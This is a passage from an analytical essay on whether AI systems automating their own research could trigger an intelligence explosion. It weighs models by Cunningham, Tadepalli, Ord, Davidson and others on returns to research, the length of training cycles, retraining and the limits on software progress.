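Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate while models improved as lawyers, managers or carers at the same pace as before.

The growth rate of broad ability depends on how fast A grows and how much each rise in A improves broad ability. Suppose a 1% rise in A initially raises broad ability by 0.5%. If A then grows twice as fast, but a 1% rise now adds only 0.25%, broad ability grows no faster than before. This could happen if better algorithms were enough to surpass people at optimising code, while other skills required data that no one had collected.

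The way developers train models is a reason to expect some of this. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

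A narrow acceleration could still be very large. Cunningham and colleagues include much of mathematics and programming among the abilities that might accelerate, and say that gains could eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. Their clean division between narrow and broad abilities is a simplification, and it assumes that AI research needs only narrow ones. If research depends on taste, and taste is hard to check, then slow progress in broad abilities would also slow the feedback loop.

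Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, holds a similar view. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is transforming research but expects friction to prevent a rapid takeoff. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement makes the next one bigger, and that the process loses no efficiency. He expects the losses to grow as companies add agents and computing power, because more of the work will be repetition.

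Lambert's main example is the gap between improving a score and improving a model. Agents can already run experiments that lower a model's error at predicting text, but the model with the lowest error is not always the one people find most useful. He argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. By that estimate, an agent that quickly reaches most of the performance may have done much less than half of the work.

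This is useful evidence from someone who does the work, but it doesn't give a value for r. Lambert also quotes an argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances. Allen's evidence is that patents per person have fallen since the nineteenth century, but this is weak support because Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research have risen. Lambert was also writing in March 2026, before OpenAI's reported success rates doubled.

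His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is also hard to place on either side of the threshold, because it depends on how progress is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of A adds about 4.5 points to that score if training compute stays fixed. Linear growth in the index would mean that A was doubling at a steady rate, which is exponential growth and corresponds to an r of 1. If A itself grew linearly, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, which would be a severe slowdown.

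### Could automation outrun the bottleneck?

The limits in the weak-link argument hold only while the automated share of the work stays the same. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research can go at most ten times faster, but better AI may also take over some of the remaining 10%. Each time the share left to people halves, the limit doubles. If the company can also move people to the remaining tasks, as in Benjamin Jones's model with ρ = −1, the limit quadruples instead.

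Jones's equation shows how fast the human share has to shrink. To keep progress at its old rate, a company needs 2^(1/r) times as much research effort after each doubling of A. Suppose AI is already so fast that people's tasks take up nearly all the time. Effort is then inversely proportional to the human share of the work, or to the square of that share if people can move. For progress to accelerate, the human share has to fall by more than the following amounts each time A doubles:

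| Returns to software research | If people stay where they are | If people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| r = 1 | 50% | 29% |
| r = 2 | 29% | 16% |

These thresholds would be higher if they accounted for the shortage of chips for experiments. They also show that acceleration is possible before AI can do every research task, even with an r of 1 or less, if automation spreads quickly enough. An r above 1 doesn't guarantee acceleration if automation stalls.

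OpenAI's data allow a very rough comparison. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could not finish alone fell from 77% to 54%, a relative drop of 30% in seven months. On four-to-eight-hour tasks the drop was 25%. If A triples each year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, so the 30% drop is close to the 29% needed at r = 1 if people can move, and well short of the 50% needed if they can't. If A grows tenfold a year, it doubled almost twice in those seven months, and the drop per doubling on the shorter tasks was only about 17%.

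These drops probably overstate how fast the human share of all research is falling. They leave out the tasks that researchers never delegate, and part of the change may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

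Automation has to keep up this pace as A rises. Suppose instead that the human share falls by the same percentage every year, however fast software improves, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise or to trust the results. Research effort then grows at a constant rate, and A settles into steady exponential growth.

The pace could also drop near the end if the last tasks are the hardest to automate. Suppose a company automated 99% of its research and could automate no more. If people stayed in their old roles, progress would speed up by at most 100-fold, then slow down as discoveries got harder. If AI took over the last 1% as well, this limit would disappear, and the outcome would depend on r and the supply of chips.

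## Judge how much more a smarter researcher discovers

Once AI systems can do every research task that people do, they may become better at those tasks than any person. We can't tell from the record of human research what would happen then. An r estimated from human teams will be too low if a slightly smarter researcher discovers far more, but reasonably accurate if extra intelligence adds little.

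### More researchers or better ones

The shortcut E = C · A includes extra researchers but leaves out smarter ones, so Ord treats its result as a lower bound. Modellers such as Eth and Davidson count researchers this way because intelligence has no agreed unit, whereas they can estimate how many copies of a model a stock of chips can run. Ord considers the lack of a model of rising intelligence an important gap in the research.

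Counting copies can also overstate progress. Tadepalli points out that, in a model that does this, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. The tasks are complements, as in the weak-link argument, with σ at 0.61.

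The table applies this model to a company with a fixed human staff. It gives research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 3 times the staff's | AI labour 300 times the staff's | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 28 | 35 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 128 | 366 |

When AI supplies three times as much labour as the staff, raising the share of tasks it can do from 75% to 90% doesn't increase output, because the company only spreads the same labour over more tasks. If the share stays at 50%, multiplying AI labour by a hundred less than doubles output.

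Capability and efficiency therefore both have to keep improving, and the slower one sets the pace. Suppose that when AI technology as a whole improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks left to people falls by μ percent. Progress accelerates only if both of these returns exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns play the same role as r. For the capability returns, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli then converts the horizon into the share of tasks left to people, using an assumption about how common long tasks are.

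The estimate for capability is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), and the estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, progress accelerated in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

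Too little AI labour is therefore a more likely obstacle than too little ability, at least while AI is catching up with people. But Tadepalli's model includes only tasks that people can do, so it leaves out research that only a superhuman mind could do. The 3.45 measures how quickly AI is taking over human tasks, not how much AI would discover after overtaking the best researchers.

### Arguments from evolution and human ability

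The best-known arguments about progress past human level are older than today's language models. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one further neutron on average and keeps growing if it leads to more than one. A pessimist can argue that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that used its gains to improve itself further would soon gain almost nothing.

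Yudkowsky bases his reply on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that brains became exponentially harder to improve. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could.

This argument assumes that selection pressure was about constant throughout, that the steps were of similar size, and that the same steps would be as easy for engineers as they were for evolution. Nobody has a unit for the size of the steps, and the conclusion depends on which unit is chosen. If constant effort brought equal percentage gains, β is 0 and any feedback causes acceleration. If it brought equal absolute gains, β is 1 and r is probably no higher than 1. Both possibilities fit the history as Yudkowsky describes it.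 His evidence counts against a very steep rise in difficulty, but it doesn't show whether r is above 1, and he calls his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified".

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* objects that evolution also had feedback loops, yet no biological explosion followed. Fitter species have larger populations and so more useful mutations, and mutation rates and mate selection can themselves evolve. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a feedback loop is enough to cause an explosion, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI redesigning itself would have a much stronger loop than any species had.

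Yudkowsky also ranks the ways to use extra computing power. He expects more minds to add the least, larger or faster minds to add more, and better-designed minds to add the most. He argues that no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual output, although a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He admits to "considerable handwaving", but Tadepalli's example of the students rests on the same intuition. It implies that models which count copies overstate what AI can do while it is weaker than the best people, and understate what it can do once it is stronger.

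A related argument starts from the premise that human ability covers a narrow range. Human brains are much alike, yet the best scientists discover far more than average ones, so a machine slightly better than the best might discover far more still. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a discussion on LessWrong, disputes that the range is narrow. It estimates that the gap between people three standard deviations below average and people three above is close to a hundredfold in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

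How long AI would take to cross that range depends on the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year. If that growth continues and efficiency also triples each year, AI would cross a hundredfold range in less than two years. With the same efficiency gains but fixed training compute, it would take about four years. A fast crossing would mean that AI surpasses the best researchers soon after it matches average ones, but it wouldn't determine how much more AI would then discover.

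### Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad's replies

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumed that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Another philosopher, Thorstad, disputes this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If each system can design a successor 10% smarter than itself, intelligence grows 117-fold over fifty generations. But if each gain is only nine tenths of the previous one (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never even triples.

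Chalmers supported the assumption by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the proportion would hold over many generations. A second criticism is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave Chalmers's assumption with little support.

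Nick Bostrom (2014) divided the problem into two parts:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the optimization power, or quality-weighted design effort, needed for one more unit of intelligence. If A stands for intelligence and λ is 1, Jones's equation makes recalcitrance proportional to A^(β − 1), so it falls as A rises if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. In Bostrom's main example, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, which means β is 0. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

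To justify that assumption, Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad points out that research effort on chips rose 18-fold, and concludes that hardware has become more recalcitrant. That doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition, because the β of 0.2 for chips means that each percentage gain takes more research than before, but each additional transistor takes far less. Bostrom was wrong to treat β as 0, but a β of 0.2 would still produce an explosion if intelligence rose in step with the number of transistors.

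Thorstad's case therefore depends on his claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

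Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, including better data and a single decisive software insight. Thorstad accepts that better data helps but sees no reason to expect a sudden leap from it, and he regards the decisive insight as a hope without evidence. His view of data fits the evidence so far, since the 12-fold saving that Patel and Han measured from newer training data was large but took six years.

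Thorstad adds that discoveries get harder because of the problem rather than the researcher, so automated researchers would run out of easy discoveries too. This is a good argument that β would stay above zero, but a researcher's greater intelligence could still outweigh the added difficulty.

He also argues that the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is extraordinary, and so needs extraordinary evidence. The claim that an acceleration will last for a few doublings is more modest, so it needs less evidence.

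### How much research must a point of capability add?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid defining intelligence. They ask how much more research a company would get from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The loop sustains itself if:

r × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit rise in ln A) > 1

They set r to 1 and the last term to 6.5, which means 4.5 points per doubling of A. The research gain per point then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

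To estimate the actual gain, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't show clearly that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spreading that over 16 points gives:

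ln(4) / 16 = 1.386 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over the same 16 points to reach it.

A higher r lowers the threshold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while effort tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would be 7% per point, so the estimated 9% would be enough. If r were 0.6, the threshold would be 26%.

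### Why the fourfold figure is weak

The fourfold gain comes from a survey of Anthropic's own engineers, published with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, and a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. The fourfold figure also refers to a different model from the 16-point gap, which is based on Opus 4.8's score.

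Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour has a one-third share of research effort, making labour four times as productive raises effort only about 1.6-fold. The table shows the effect when r is 1.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if research rises as much as productivity | Loop strength if labour's share is one third |
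|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 11.7-fold | 15.4% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Lines of code are an even worse measure. Anthropic reported that code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But an engineer with an AI system may write more code for the same result, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

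The estimate could also be too low, because it averages over a period when the benefit of better models was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

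If the gain per point started at zero and rose evenly over the 16 points, an average of 9% would mean a current gain of about 17%, which is above the threshold. If the true productivity gain were twofold, the current gain would be only about 9%. An average below the threshold therefore doesn't show that the loop is still too weak. A company could measure this better by comparing research output before and after each new model arrives, ideally giving it to some randomly chosen teams first.

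### What a smarter model is worth in copies

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a way to compare quality with quantity. They write AI labour as:

AI labour = K · C^γ

K is inference compute, and C is capability, defined here as e raised to the ECI score. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much a better model is worth relative to more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. One extra ECI point is then worth 16% to 35% more copies of the old model.

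These numbers provide a rough test of Ord's lower bound. A company can use a doubling of A to run twice as many researchers on the same compute, since E = C · A, or to make its researchers smarter by 4.5 ECI points, which is worth 2.0 to 3.9 times as many copies. Making researchers smarter is therefore about as good as adding more of them at the low end of the range, and almost twice as good at the high end.

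At the high end, AI labour would grow roughly with the square of A, so the labour-only r would need to exceed only about 0.5 for progress to accelerate. With OpenAI's inputs, the labour-only r was 0.32 if efficiency triples each year, which is too low, and 0.67 if it grows tenfold each year, which is enough. A forecast that counts only the number of copies, and not how much smarter they are, can therefore predict a slowdown when it should predict acceleration.

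The estimate of γ is fragile, though. It combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, all now old. The formula also treats each gain in quality as equal to some number of copies, the same assumption behind the example of the students who outdo Radford. If there are discoveries that no number of weaker researchers could make, no fixed γ can describe how much a better model is worth.

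### Naam's case and the choice of axes

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This range follows, for example, from the γ above if inference for the AI workforce takes 10% of research spending. Each ECI point then adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, but it would need to add 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

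That gap would narrow as AI took over more of the work. If AI did all the thinking, and inference took a third of research spending, each point would add 5% to 10%. With r at 1, this is still too little, but much closer to enough than Naam's figure suggests. A calculation based on today's partly automated research is a poor guide to the loop after full automation.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's wider argument that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no acceleration, although METR has since reported one at Anthropic. Smith also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and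 that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This again puts β above zero but doesn't show that it exceeds λ.

Naam claims that each gain helps less, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gains are growing. Both could be right at different times, because the gains may grow while AI is taking over tasks from people and shrink once experiments become the main constraint.

In a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. This agrees with Yudkowsky's ranking, in which more minds add the least. Naam's argument supports a low λ and weakens forecasts that depend on huge numbers of copies, but it doesn't show that better researchers would also add little.

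The observation that capability grows slowly with resources has a different weakness, because it depends on how one measures capability. On the ECI, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so equal gains in score need exponentially growing resources. But if capability is e raised to the power of the ECI score, as in the formula for AI labour, the same doubling multiplies capability about 90-fold. The same data can therefore seem to show either sharply diminishing returns or an explosion.

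Thorstad's evidence from games has the same problem. Chess and Go ratings rise linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but the ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score about ten times the opponent's. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The case for a logarithmic compute scale in the LessWrong discussion is that it gives a simpler description and corresponds better to IQ. Those are good reasons to draw the graph that way, but they don't show how much more a higher-scoring system discovers.

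Cunningham and colleagues' condition does not depend on the units used to measure capability. Rescaling capability so that each doubling of A adds twice as many units halves the research each unit adds, so the loop strength stays the same. An argument from a graph of capability against computing power therefore leaves out how much extra research the extra capability produces, which decides the question.

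### What mathematics shows

Mathematics is the clearest case so far of AI surpassing the best human researchers. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that by autumn 2026 AI had solved, in 88 hours, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award.

Patel argues that AI research has the same features that made this possible. Where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He adds that current systems work about ten times as fast as people.

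This is strong evidence that human ability isn't a natural limit for AI in fields where answers are easy to check. A model that learns by attempting problems and checking its answers doesn't need a person who can already solve them. Mathematics also shows why steady gains on a test can be misleading. A model can gain the same number of points each year and discover almost nothing new until it is good enough to solve open problems. It may then solve many in quick succession.

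The evidence on whether better researchers matter more than additional ones is mixed. Thousands of mathematicians had failed to solve some of these problems, which suggests that adding more ordinary researchers wouldn't have been enough. But Patel attributes AI's success to great persistence as well as a superhuman ability to connect ideas from different fields. A company can get more persistence by running more copies for longer, but connecting ideas that no single person knows requires a better researcher.

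We can't yet estimate β from AI's gains in mathematics. Patel describes those gains as low-hanging fruit, and we should expect a new kind of researcher to find many problems that are easy for it but were hard for people. The pace of progress in the years after AI has solved those problems will show how quickly the rest get harder. The recent progress also came while companies were rapidly adding chips, so it doesn't test what software could do alone.

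Practice can also cost more in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but a company often has to train a model to check an idea about training. Suppose an AI system needs 10,000 practice attempts to become an outstanding researcher. If each attempt takes a $1,000 experiment, the practice costs $10 million, which a leading company can easily afford. At $5 million per experiment, which is 1% of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, it costs $50 billion. The precedent of mathematics therefore applies best to improvements that show up in small experiments.

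## Allow for the length of each cycle and for upper limits

Jones's equation assumes that automated researchers benefit from each improvement the moment they find it, which is why A reaches infinity on a fixed date whenever r stays above 1. Real AI systems improve in steps. Researchers find a better training method, a company spends weeks or months training a model with it, and only then can the better model start looking for the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity on a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

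### Why steps rule out most infinities

A_n is the level of AI after n passes round the loop, and T_n is the length of the nth pass. If every pass takes three months, a company completes four a year. Each pass adds a finite amount, so A is finite on every date, even if it grows far faster than exponentially. For example, if A starts at 2 and each pass squares it, A is 65,536 after one year and a 78-digit number after two.

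To reach infinity, a company would have to fit infinitely many passes into a finite time, so the passes would have to shorten quickly. If they take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, they don't shorten quickly enough. Ten passes take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5, and the total keeps rising without limit. If they take one year, then half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

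T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

(A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + … is infinite

Ord calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher who wrote paradoxes about fitting endless steps into a finite time. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the passes shorten as 1/n, A stays finite even if each pass multiplies it by 2^A. If they shorten only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, A becomes infinite even if the nth pass adds just 1/n.

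Every real training run takes some time, so Ord concludes that the ordinary case is growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. An r above 1 still implies acceleration, but no longer implies that A becomes infinite by a particular date.

Many forecasters track the doubling time, but it can't be used to tell the two kinds of growth apart. In the example where A multiplies itself, the first pass contains one doubling, the next two, and the one after that four. The doubling time therefore falls from three months to about six weeks, then to about three weeks, and approaches zero, while the generation time stays at three months. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

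### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

Solomonoff (1985), one of the founders of AI research, built an early model of a loop with shortening cycles in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He expected it to halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and faster still as the number of artificial ones grew. Depending on how much people spent on the machines, his equations reached infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years. Like Ord, he took these infinities to mean that the equations break down before that point.

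Ord retells the idea in a simpler form. Computing speed doubles in two years, which makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test each new machine.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Date with no minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
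|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes before 4 years | 7.75 years |

The minimum doesn't affect the first four doublings. After that, speed grows 16-fold a year instead of rising to infinity, and by the end of year four it is 32 times its starting level. That is still very fast. With no feedback, every doubling would take two years, so the twentieth would arrive after 40 years.

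Ord expects AI progress to follow a similar path. It would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as automation shortens each cycle, settle into much faster exponential growth once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The exponential phase assumes that each cycle multiplies A by the same factor. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth in that phase would be linear, and if the factor kept growing, progress would keep accelerating. Even a steady pace could be disruptive, since research at ten times the human speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

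### What sets the length of a cycle

The loops that could improve AI differ in length. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting a model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) can take seconds. But the very short loops soon stop producing gains, because a better scaffold can improve the performance of an unchanged model only up to a limit.

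To produce a new model, a company has to run experiments, carry out the main training run, do the post-training and test the result. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that, as of March 2025, the training run for a leading model took about three months, while one to two years passed between such models. Most of the cycle therefore fell outside the training run, and automated researchers might be able to shorten that part by working faster.

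Training runs also lose time to interruptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that pretraining a language model used 21% of the chips' peak speed when training ran steadily, but 18% on average once the slow periods after restarts were included. A loss of that size would lengthen a 90-day run to 105 days.

Testing can set a minimum length for each cycle that more AI labour doesn't reduce. If a company insists on two weeks of safety tests before it lets a new model do research, it can't complete more than 26 generations a year. Forecasts of very fast takeoffs usually leave out this limit.

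### Retraining from scratch

Eth and Davidson say the two major obstacles to a software-only explosion are the shortage of computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new generation of models. Their main answer to the second is that companies could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could train its next model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model.

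If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the runs will never take more than 20 months in total, however many there are. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. Mathematically, this satisfies Ord's Zeno condition, but only because most of the runs are impossibly short. In the 90% case, the runs shrink to six days after about 18 months. If six days were the minimum, the company would still have trained 22 generations of models before reaching it.

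Davidson's note estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. Without retraining, he thinks software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The same is true in the first worked example (r = 1.2, β = 1). With retraining, software has to double a sixth time so that the company can also halve the length of its training runs. In the worked example, retraining means that each doubling of A takes 11% less time than the one before, instead of 13% less. The first ten doublings take 6.3 years instead of 5.8, and the smooth equation reaches infinity after 110 months instead of 93, about a fifth later.

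Retraining has a larger effect if progress would otherwise be explosive. If the pace of progress would have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining means it doubles only once for every two doublings.

This calculation assumes that training runs have already become shorter by the time AI takes over the research, and that a company can finish a run sooner by spreading it over more chips. Davidson built a simple simulation of the case where full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. The table gives the months from full automation until software becomes infinite in the model.

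| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining now makes the acceleration take two to three and a half times as long. Part of the delay comes from the model's assumption that half of the training compute goes to retraining and only half to research. Davidson concludes from these results that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months of full automation, unless training runs get shorter first or companies find large gains that don't need retraining.

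Eth and Davidson list several such gains: better scaffolds and prompts, short rounds of post-training, and changes to parts of an existing model, among others. Reducing the compute needed to run a finished model also takes effect at once, and it directly increases the number of automated researchers. It is unclear how far these methods could go without a new base model, and Ord's point about scaffolds suggests that each would eventually stall.

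Eth and Davidson accept that retraining could still block acceleration altogether if shortening training runs used up so much of the efficiency gains that the remainder couldn't keep r above 1. They consider a delay more likely, but they have no data on how short a frontier training run can become.

### When better data takes longer to make

A shortage of data would also lengthen each cycle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that much recent progress came from data that captures what human experts already know. Once AI is better than those experts, it has to create better examples itself, which takes more thought and computing power. Each new invention also adds to the shortage. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of pages about it, but nobody will have written about a successor that an AI has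 just discovered.

The essay argues that such delays lengthen every step by a similar proportion, so each step is still shorter than the last. In the worked example, making every doubling take 50% longer would change the first three from 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months to 18, 15.7 and 13.6.

The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If it grew by more than 15% with each doubling, perhaps because good examples became harder to produce, each step would take longer than the last. The essay gives a plausible reason to expect a constant handicap, but no measurements. It also says that algorithms that work only at larger scale "could very plausibly block" a software-only explosion.

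### How much room is left

Some parts of AI development are already close to a limit. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, gives the example of electric motors, which are about 90% efficient, so no discovery can improve their efficiency by more than about 11%. Training runs are limited by the peak speed of their chips. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, training the mid-sized models used about 51% of that peak, which leaves room for just under a doubling in speed. Training in the *Beam Model Technical Report* used 21%, which leaves room for almost a fivefold gain.

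These limits apply only to how fast a chip performs a given calculation. A better algorithm can avoid the calculation, and nobody knows the minimum amount of calculation that intelligence requires.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the total room for improvement. They start from human learning. A brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 over 30 years. They assume that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 operations, 10,000 times as many. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a gain of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which they widen to a range of two to six.

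They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the network | 10–100,000-fold |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3–10-fold |
| Better-quality data | 3–300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100-fold |
| Combining and extending the best human variations | 3–10-fold |
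| A better learning algorithm | 3–30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10-fold |

Multiplying these together gives between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure looked extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or a millionfold to ten-quadrillionfold gain.

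The estimate contains a lot of guesswork, as they acknowledge. The cut from 14 to 10 was a judgement that changed the answer by a factor of 10,000. The largest item depends on assuming that a brain takes in one piece of data a second, and that brains follow the same rule as language models for how much data a network of a given size needs. If we counted a thousand pieces a second instead, the brain would look much less short of data.

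Multiplying the gains may also overstate the total. In the experiments by Gundlach's team and by Patel and Han, combined improvements produced only about 70% as many doublings as the separate gains implied. The same shortfall here would reduce the range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude to roughly 3 to 10.

Past progress is another reason for caution. The 700-fold gain on the GPT-2 measure between 2019 and 2026 is a little under three orders of magnitude. Even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range requires about twice as many further doublings as that measure has recorded so far.

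Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same method but assumes a larger training run, and estimates that software has about 12 orders of magnitude of room to improve. For chip technology, it estimates about two orders of magnitude with current methods and six in total. If these figures are roughly right, software has the most room to improve.

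An explosion could also stop well before it produces the best possible software. Ord points out that neural networks may have a lower ceiling than other designs, that some skills may need data no company can collect, and that the starting AI may have weaknesses it can't overcome.

### How a distant ceiling affects acceleration

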